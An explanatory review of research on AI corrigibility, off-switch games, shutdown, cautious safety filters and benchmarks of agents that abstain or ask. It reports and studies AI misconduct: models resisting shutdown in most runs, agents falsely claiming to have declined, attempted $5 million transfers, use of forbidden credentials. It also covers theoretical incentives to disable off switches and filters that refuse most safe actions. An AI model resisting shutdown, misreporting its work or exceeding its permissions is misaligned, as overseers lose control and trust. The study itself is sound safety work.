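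The theorem about deferring to a rational human assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about U. Carey's faulty agent has wrong beliefs, and learning can't fix them because none of the reward functions it considers is the true one. It has the same problem as the coin agent, except that its error concerns the objective. Carey argues that a designer who could guarantee a flawless prior and reward function would have much less need for an off switch.

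### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines an agent that infers what a human wants from a series of orders. The agent assumes that the human's reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, and estimates the weights. If its model is correct, the best such agent does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and better if the human sometimes gives bad orders. In the long run, it obeys only orders that really are best.

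How well this works depends on the features in the agent's model. Suppose the model has two features, and the three available actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No weighting of the features makes the middle action better than both of the others. If the human orders that action because of a feature missing from the model, such as comfort, the agent treats the order as a mistake and ignores it.

In Milli and colleagues' simulations, agents that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient agents. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore give the agent too many features rather than too few.

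The agent can also misjudge how often the human makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that, under their model of human mistakes, this error doesn't affect the choices of an agent that has no prior and picks the weights that make the orders most probable. Misjudging the human's reliability makes all its weights too large or too small by the same factor, so its ranking of the actions doesn't change. The error can affect the agent that would be best under a correct model, because the balance it strikes between the orders and its prior depends on how reliable it thinks the human is.

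Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to obey if that order were its only evidence. An agent with the right features would almost always choose to obey, so if the agent finds that it often would have disobeyed, it takes this as a sign of missing features and keeps obeying from then on. In simulations, the test helped agents that lacked features and didn't harm the others.

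Carey describes an error that the test misses. Suppose the agent's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the agent performs the bad one whenever it chooses either. The agent predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the test, then performs the bad action forever. If the good action were shutting down, the agent would never shut down. The fault is in the agent's model of its own actions, so doubt about the objective doesn't help.

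### An agent that has learned all it can

An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the research programme of Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's creators. The argument runs as follows:

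1. The agent defers because the human knows something about U that it doesn't.
2. It may be able to learn the same thing by observing people, without letting them stop it.
3. Once it has learned all it can, the human's decision tells it nothing new, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

Suppose the agent could disable its switch and then study the human closely enough to judge the action with a 2% error rate. By the same formula as before, this would be worth 8.78, compared with 7.9 for waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give the agent an incentive to disable its switch.

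Now suppose the agent has become 99.9% sure that the action is good. A refusal from a human with a 10% error rate lowers the odds from 999:1 to 111:1. The agent would stop only if the odds fell below 2:1, which takes three independent refusals. If the agent thinks one person is repeating the same mistake, it may count all their refusals as one and carry on.

Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by acting on it. If it has learned the wrong thing, they say, its prior is at fault, and any method of learning values from data could have the same problem. Critics answer that people want an off switch precisely for cases where the agent has learned the wrong thing. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about how likely the agent's prior is to be wrong.

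Corrigibility means accepting correction, including shutdown. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* proposes a different kind of humility, in which the agent accepts that its whole formula for learning what people want could be wrong. If the designer just added this doubt to the prior as another hypothesis, the agent could come to reject it after seeing more evidence, like any other hypothesis. Nobody has yet precisely specified an alternative.

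Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried because a shutdown request is evidence that something may be badly wrong. The example supports this when the stakes are high. Suppose the bad outcome is worth −2,000 instead of −20. After one refusal, the agent that was 99.9% sure still sees a 0.9% chance of harm, which makes the action worth about −8, so it stops. Thorstad argues that expecting agents to ignore urgent warnings of catastrophe requires assuming they are badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. Carey's sign error is one way such confusion could arise. A warning also has no effect on an agent that assigns the catastrophe zero probability.

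Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three models, the resistance disappeared when researchers explained how to comply or why they wanted the shutdown. Clear requests evidently reduce resistance, but we can't tell from these results whether the models complied because they doubted their objective.

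A harmless objective doesn't guarantee deference either. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a benign goal still has an incentive to make human intervention less likely if it sees no value in being corrected. The incentive can disappear if the agent is unsure of its goal, or if it expects people to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal. Doubt about the world model can therefore support deference even when the agent is certain of its objective. In the running example, the 10% chance of harm could equally come from a side effect the agent may have failed to predict. The agent would still gain by waiting, provided the human could recognise the danger.

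### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The agent may not receive the human's decision correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant, Rob, that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice approves 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average. If Rob might mishear her answer with probability e, whether it is yes or no, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so a 1.3% chance of mishearing is enough to make Rob book without asking.

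Neth adds that the agent may not value information at all. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its own updating. Such an agent can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

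The agent may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

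| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on 2.0 and block it on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the agent asks, and the average value rises to 1.75. Under the best joint policy, the agent bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

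The agent could always defer without loss if it told the human everything it knew. In this example, full disclosure would raise the average value to 2. But partial improvements in what the human sees or what the agent can communicate can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the agent runs one of the two types of code without asking under the best joint policy. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the agent send one more message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

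These results describe the best policies for a single round in which both sides want the same thing and asking carries no penalty. It is unclear how often such examples arise in practice. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: it knows the human's values from its observations, it controls its own shutdown, it can see everything the human sees, and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Few real systems would meet all four.

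### Hedging over models of the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for agents that perform well across a whole class of models of the human. A worst-case (maxmin) rule does this, but it can make the agent more or less deferential depending on which of its models the agent distrusts. The table applies this rule to the running example, with the chance of harm and the human's error rate either fixed or anywhere within a range.

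| Chance of harm | Human error rate | Worst case for acting | Worst case for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.7 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 7 | 5.7 | Act |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 1 | 3.1 | Wait |

In the first row, the agent doubts its own judgement of the action, so it lets the human decide. In the second, it doubts only the human, so it bypasses them, although waiting would have been worth 7.9 at a human error rate of 0.1. Neth argues more generally that agents focused on the worst case may avoid information because it could mislead them.

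When the agent is unsure of both the chance of harm and the human's error rate, whether it waits depends on how wide each range is. If the human's error rate could be as high as 0.3, the agent waits only if its range for the chance of harm extends above about 0.18. A designer who adds pessimistic models of the human, perhaps to stop the agent from trusting a careless operator, must also add enough pessimistic models of the agent's own actions to keep it deferential. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is biased toward deference because it applies worst-case reasoning to its own plans but not to the mentor's.

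The multiplier rule favours deference more reliably, as long as the baseline includes the harm. Suppose the baseline has a 0.1 chance of harm and a human who errs 30% of the time. An agent that ignores model error acts, because the expected value is 7 for acting and 5.7 for waiting. Once λ exceeds about 0.042, it waits. Under the baseline, the probability of losing 20 is 0.1 if the agent acts and only 0.03 if it waits, so pessimism about outcomes lowers the value of acting more.

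If the baseline omits the harm, the same rule makes the agent less deferential. Acting is worth 10 for every λ, because the agent considers its payoff certain. Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 9 without hedging, 8.4 with λ = 0.1 and 4.5 with λ = 0.5. The agent hedges only against the human's errors, so hedging strengthens its preference for acting alone.

### Deference that doesn't rest on doubt

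*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two alternatives to uncertainty about the objective, neither of which requires the agent to believe that the human knows better. An indifferent agent receives a modified reward that gives it no incentive to cause or prevent shutdown, and an "ignorant" agent behaves as though it will never be shut down.

Carey tests a simple form of indifference, in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals what it would have expected from continuing. This works in Carey's game if avoiding the off switch reduces the agent's reward even slightly. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a slight benefit, for example because the agent can use the switch's parts for something else. A large fixed reward for shutting down also fails, because the agent then shuts down even when it is working properly.

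Engineers could instead program the agent to obey every shutdown order. In Carey's game, the human can then order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. The human gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9 instead of a loss. However, a faulty agent will still avoid situations where the switch works, if it can. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in an agent that has no incentive to remove it. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation reduces that incentive by penalising the agent for disabling its switch.

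Adjusting what an agent wants is a hard way to remove its incentive to interfere with shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions that look harmless will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else it wants. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that it tries to do well however long it runs without trying to run longer.

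Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. They learned to choose almost at random between the available run lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The loss has no upper limit, and it occurs even when nobody objects to the longer run.

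Another approach ranks deference above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can make an agent meet a standard set of corrigibility criteria in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut down and earn 0 forever, or tamper with its reward and permanently earn more than twice the highest normal amount. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority. The agent considers its task only when choosing among actions that satisfy the safety rewards.

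In the running example, such an agent would always wait, whatever it believed about the action or the human. The next table compares its true averages with those of the agent from the off-switch game, which waits only when its beliefs favour waiting.

| Agent's prior | True chance of harm | Human error rate | Waits only if it expects to gain | Always waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
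| Correct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Omits the harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Omits the harm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.7 |

Compulsory waiting loses 1.3 when the prior is right and the human is unreliable, and gains up to 4.7 when the prior omits the harm. Designers are therefore better served by compulsory waiting if they trust the overseer more than the agent's prior, and by deference based on doubt if they trust the prior more. Compulsory waiting still requires an accurate world model, because the agent has to recognise which of its actions would bypass the human. An agent that confused shutting down with carrying on, as in Carey's example, could break the rule without detecting it.

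## Measuring whether a hedging agent is safer or only inactive

An agent that never acts rarely causes accidents, so a low accident rate doesn't show that hedging works. Suppose an agent bets on tails for each of 100 coins, and 50 of them land heads 60% of the time while the other 50 land heads 40% of the time. On average, it loses 10 per round on the first group and gains 10 on the second. The last three agents in the table each stay out of half the bets.

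| Coins the agent avoids | Average loss on the first group | Average gain on the second group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Half of them, at random | 5 | 5 |
| The 50 on which it would lose | 0 | 10 |
| The 50 on which it would win | 10 | 0 |

An evaluator who recorded only losses would conclude that the random agent had become twice as safe.

### What to record

Any hedging agent can be compared with an unhedged version that skips tasks at random. Suppose the unhedged agent causes harm in a share H of its tasks and completes a share C. If it abandoned a random fraction q of its tasks before starting, these shares would fall to (1 − q)H and (1 − q)C. A hedging agent that abandons the same fraction shows judgement only if it causes less harm or completes more tasks than this, without doing worse on the other measure.

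An evaluator should count requests for help separately, because they take up someone's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines several agents that compete for one person's attention. An agent can keep working while its question waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The evaluator should therefore measure the human time an agent uses as well as the number of questions it asks.

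Stopping can also cause harm. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a self-driving car that keeps waiting can create a deadlock or make other drivers less predictable. The paper suggests weighing the unsafe actions a system accepts against the safe ones it needlessly defers, and measuring how often the system recovers.

The evaluator also has to vary the model error, testing at least a correct baseline, an error inside the robustness set and an error outside it. For example, a constraint agent with a baseline chance of heads of 0.4 and an entropy budget of 0.02 bets on tails. If the true chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.45, both within its budget, it gains 0.2 or 0.1 a round on average. If the true chance is 0.6, which is outside the budget, it loses 0.2 a round, and tests confined to the robustness set would miss that loss.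 An evaluator who tested only dangerous worlds would also have missed the infra-Bayesian agent's overcaution, which showed up only when most worlds were safe.

Testing whether an agent is safe requires watching it act, not only checking its world model's predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that an agent is safe, because a planner may exploit the errors that remain.

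### Robots whose world models are wrong

The most direct tests of hedging in learned systems use robots with safety filters. The robot's world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. The filter estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure from the predicted state. If the robot could not, the filter replaces the action with one from a backup policy. An error in the world model can make the filter intervene too late.

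Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compared four filters on robots whose world models were wrong:

- LatentSafe trusts the world model.
- ACoFi adjusts its threshold when its own safety estimates are inconsistent with one another.
- UNISafe trains several predictors and treats a situation as unsafe if they disagree too much. It comes from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.
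- Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes.

At each step, their filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. It uses recent distances to set a radius q, up to a fixed maximum, and values the next predicted state ẑ at

min V(z) over all z within distance q of ẑ,

where V is the ordinary safety estimate. This is a worst-case rule whose robustness set grows when predictions fail and shrinks when they succeed. Lanzani's concern parameter follows the fit of an agent's models in a similar way.

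In the first task, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. A slippery patch, absent from the training data, made the car go 50% faster than the model predicted. In the run that Cao and Bansal describe, the other filters let the car crash. UNISafe's predictors agreed as closely on the patch as off it, although they were all wrong on the patch. The observed error rose sharply when the car reached the patch, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

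In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. Cao and Bansal also made the model worse by doubling or halving the time step it assumed, or by giving it images up to four steps old. UNISafe then had the lowest failure rate, but it often left the task unfinished. Their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

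Cao and Bansal suggest that UNISafe stalled because its predictors disagreed more often on the arm's task, which was more varied than the car's. The filter treated each disagreement as a danger and repeatedly called the backup policy, often from unfamiliar states that the backup policy couldn't leave. Their own filter doesn't avoid states just because they are unfamiliar. In one run, it pulled the arm away from the vase, its safety estimate rose, and it returned control to the task policy.

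Their filter also left more tasks unfinished as the model got worse, because nobody had trained the task policy to resume after an interruption. They argue that an unfinished task matters less than a failure, since a stalled robot can still continue and a toppled vase is a permanent loss. But the same argument favours UNISafe, because a robot that stalls is better than one that fails if the failure is bad enough.

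The third task used a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, in 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When the images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many runs as theirs. UNISafe's predictors again agreed on wrong predictions. UNISafe didn't stall here, but a replay follows a fixed recording, so it can't show whether a filter would stall in normal use.

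So UNISafe was overconfident with the car and the stale images, and overcautious with the simulated arm. Disagreement among predictors measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which can differ greatly from how wrong their predictions are.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius q. With their settings for the simulated arm, the share of such steps is at most 0.3 + 17/T over T steps, with 95% probability. For 100 steps the bound is 47%, which is a weak guarantee. The bound also covers prediction errors rather than failures, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Like other safeguards that react to errors, the filter offers little protection if the first error is fatal.

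### Comparing filters with random stopping

Seo and colleagues give exact rates for a simpler task, in which a simulated arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. The last column of the table shows how often the unfiltered robot would have failed if it had abandoned runs at random, leaving the same share unfinished as each filter did.

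| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Failure with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 41% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 41% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with a broader measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 30% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 36% |

UNISafe clearly became safer by choosing better actions rather than by doing less, since it halved the failures and also raised the success rate. A version with a broader uncertainty measure, which doesn't separate the model's ignorance from ordinary randomness in the task, had 20 fewer failures per thousand runs than standard UNISafe but also 180 fewer successes. That trade is worth making only if a failure is more than nine times as bad as a success is good. In 1,000 runs, even the reduction in failures could easily be due to chance.

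COMBO penalises unfamiliar actions during training but does not measure uncertainty. It overrode 55% of the robot's actions, yet had more failures and fewer successes than stopping at random. In Chris Gaskett's 2003 experiments, extreme pessimism similarly made a learner do more harm.

Caution can block helpful updates, to a degree that depends on the setting. *When Should a World Model Move?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting method that updates a model's estimate of the current state only in groups of cases where separate data show, with high confidence, that updating helps. In a simulation, requiring this confidence cut the chance of allowing updates in any harmful group from 6.96% to 0.0001%, but it also cut the rate of allowing them in helpful groups from 98.2% to 66.6%.

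The losses reported here measure prediction error, not harm. On 28,684 real monthly series, the cautious method updated 14% of the estimates and had an average loss of 0.588. The average loss was 0.599 for never updating and 0.621 for always updating. Updating a random 14% would have given about 0.602. In a grid-world navigation task, always updating was best, with a loss of 0.094 compared with 0.185 for never updating. The cautious method's loss was 0.122, so it gave up about a third of the possible improvement.

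### When the model leaves out the hazard

A filter can also be overcautious because its world model has discarded information the filter needs. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a planner pushed a ball through a maze with a block in a random place. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's latent state didn't retain it because nothing in the training required that.

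The first of three filters used the world model's latent state, the second used a latent state trained partly on examples labelled safe or unsafe, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. With thresholds set so that each filter missed about 2% of hazards, the filters refused 30%, 32% and 16% of safe actions, respectively. The table shows the results of running the planner with each filter.

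| Information the filter used | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| World model's latent state | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| Latent state trained partly on safety labels | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 7% |

The filter that used the world model's latent state wasn't merely inactive. It did better than cancelling 61% of runs at random, which would have left collisions in about 19% of runs and let the agent reach only 28% of the goals. But the filter had learned more about the walls than about the block. It missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 2% of all hazards.

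Mootz and colleagues exposed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter never distinguished between the two scenes, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter with the separate encoder accepted the safe push and refused the dangerous one in 86% of pairs.

They also prove how many safe actions a poor representation can force a filter to refuse. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that gives one answer per cell. To catch every hazard in the data, this filter must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. With 100 groups of latent states, it had to refuse 96–97% of safe actions when using the world model's latent state and 44–46% when using the separate encoder. Real filters can distinguish cases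 within a cell, so they refuse fewer safe actions.

A model's uncertainty may not reveal that a hazard has disappeared from its predictions. In a driving simulator, *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* found that a planner avoided no obstacles unless it received their coordinates separately. Disagreement among its predictors detected obstacles about as well as guessing, scoring 0.52 where guessing scores 0.5.

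### Language-model agents that abstain

Researchers also use pairs of tasks to test language models. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs in which the agent should act on one version and refuse or ask on the other. The versions differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting evidence. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

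Across 17 models, agents correctly carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined. An agent that picked 80.6% of tasks at random to act on would have declined only 19.4%, so the models showed some judgement. A single combined score can hide differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each got about 59% of pairs right, but Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4% of the others, while Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and declined 79.0%.

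The models were no more careful with tasks that would change something, correctly declining 58.5% of them, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. When the warning appeared during the task, the agent had seen it before failing in 74% of the failures. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it acted and then said it had declined, so an evaluator who read only its final message would have recorded a safe refusal.

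### Language-model agents that ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured several pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing or obscured information. The table gives the results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

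| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The main score is the harmonic mean of the last two columns, which penalises both silence and constant questioning. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would score 14.5%. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model on a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and solved more tasks.

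Asking for clarification may not prevent the most harmful errors. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and agent software on 48 tasks, with the goal, the context or the rules made ambiguous or left out. Unclear goals lowered task completion by 57 percentage points. Unclear rules lowered completion by only 2 points but lowered compliance with the intended rules by 73 points. For example, an agent might set the right file permissions but use forbidden credentials to do it.

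Huang and colleagues estimated the value of the agents' questions by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked one with the same system's average result on the fully specified task. By this estimate, answers could help agents complete unfinished work but would not prevent most rule violations. An agent without a clear goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but an agent that hasn't been told about a rule can finish the task without noticing that anything is missing.

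Users' answers to an agent's questions may not help either. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users often left requirements unstated in requests for information. Of the models tested, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of these cases. On the same tasks, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five did worse. About 9% of the users' answers conflicted with the task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and every user named a year the site had no data for.

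### How far these results reach

The robots moved blocks, a tomato and a simulated globe, and researchers chose most of the errors in advance. Cao and Bansal's two main disturbances, wrong timing and old images, both produced a mismatch that the robot could observe before it failed. If an error had produced no such mismatch, their filter would also have relied on its model.

The samples are also too small to provide much information about rare disasters. After twenty runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

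Few tests involve irreversible harm. In Liu and colleagues' sandboxes, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a low simulated balance stopped them. Such tests can count dangerous attempts but can't measure how well people or other safeguards would respond. The language-model benchmarks also don't give the agents an explicit robustness set. They measure whether an agent stops at the right time, but not why, so a designer can't use them to choose a decision rule.

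### What to change when a test goes badly

An agent is timid if it leaves many tasks unfinished but prevents little more harm than random stopping would. The designer can lower λ or loosen the threshold, but should first check what happens after the agent pauses. Cao and Bansal's robot might have finished more tasks if its task policy had been trained to resume after a pause. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that the agent name a specific unmet condition, such as a missing approval, each time it pauses. The agent then blocks only the next step, and asks a question, runs a check or hands over the decision.

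If harm occurs while the agent's measure of uncertainty stays low, the agent is falsely confident, and making it more cautious about uncertainty won't help. The differences between the outputs of UNISafe's predictors were no larger on the slippery patch than elsewhere, so any threshold strict enough to stop the car there would have stopped it everywhere. The agent needs a different signal, such as its observed prediction errors or an alarm that doesn't depend on its model. If the agent receives a warning but continues, as many language models did, the designer can block irreversible actions until the agent or a person resolves the warning.

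An agent whose robustness set covers the wrong errors can have a good overall record and still frequently cause one kind of harm, as the filter that lost track of the block did. Tightening that filter's threshold to miss only 0.2% of hazards would have made it refuse 67% of safe actions, and it still couldn't have located the block. The designer has to add the missing hazard to what the agent represents, as the separate encoder did, and then test the agent on pairs of situations that differ only in that hazard. An encoder can recover only what the sensors record, so if the camera doesn't capture the block, the robot needs another sensor or a mentor who can see it.
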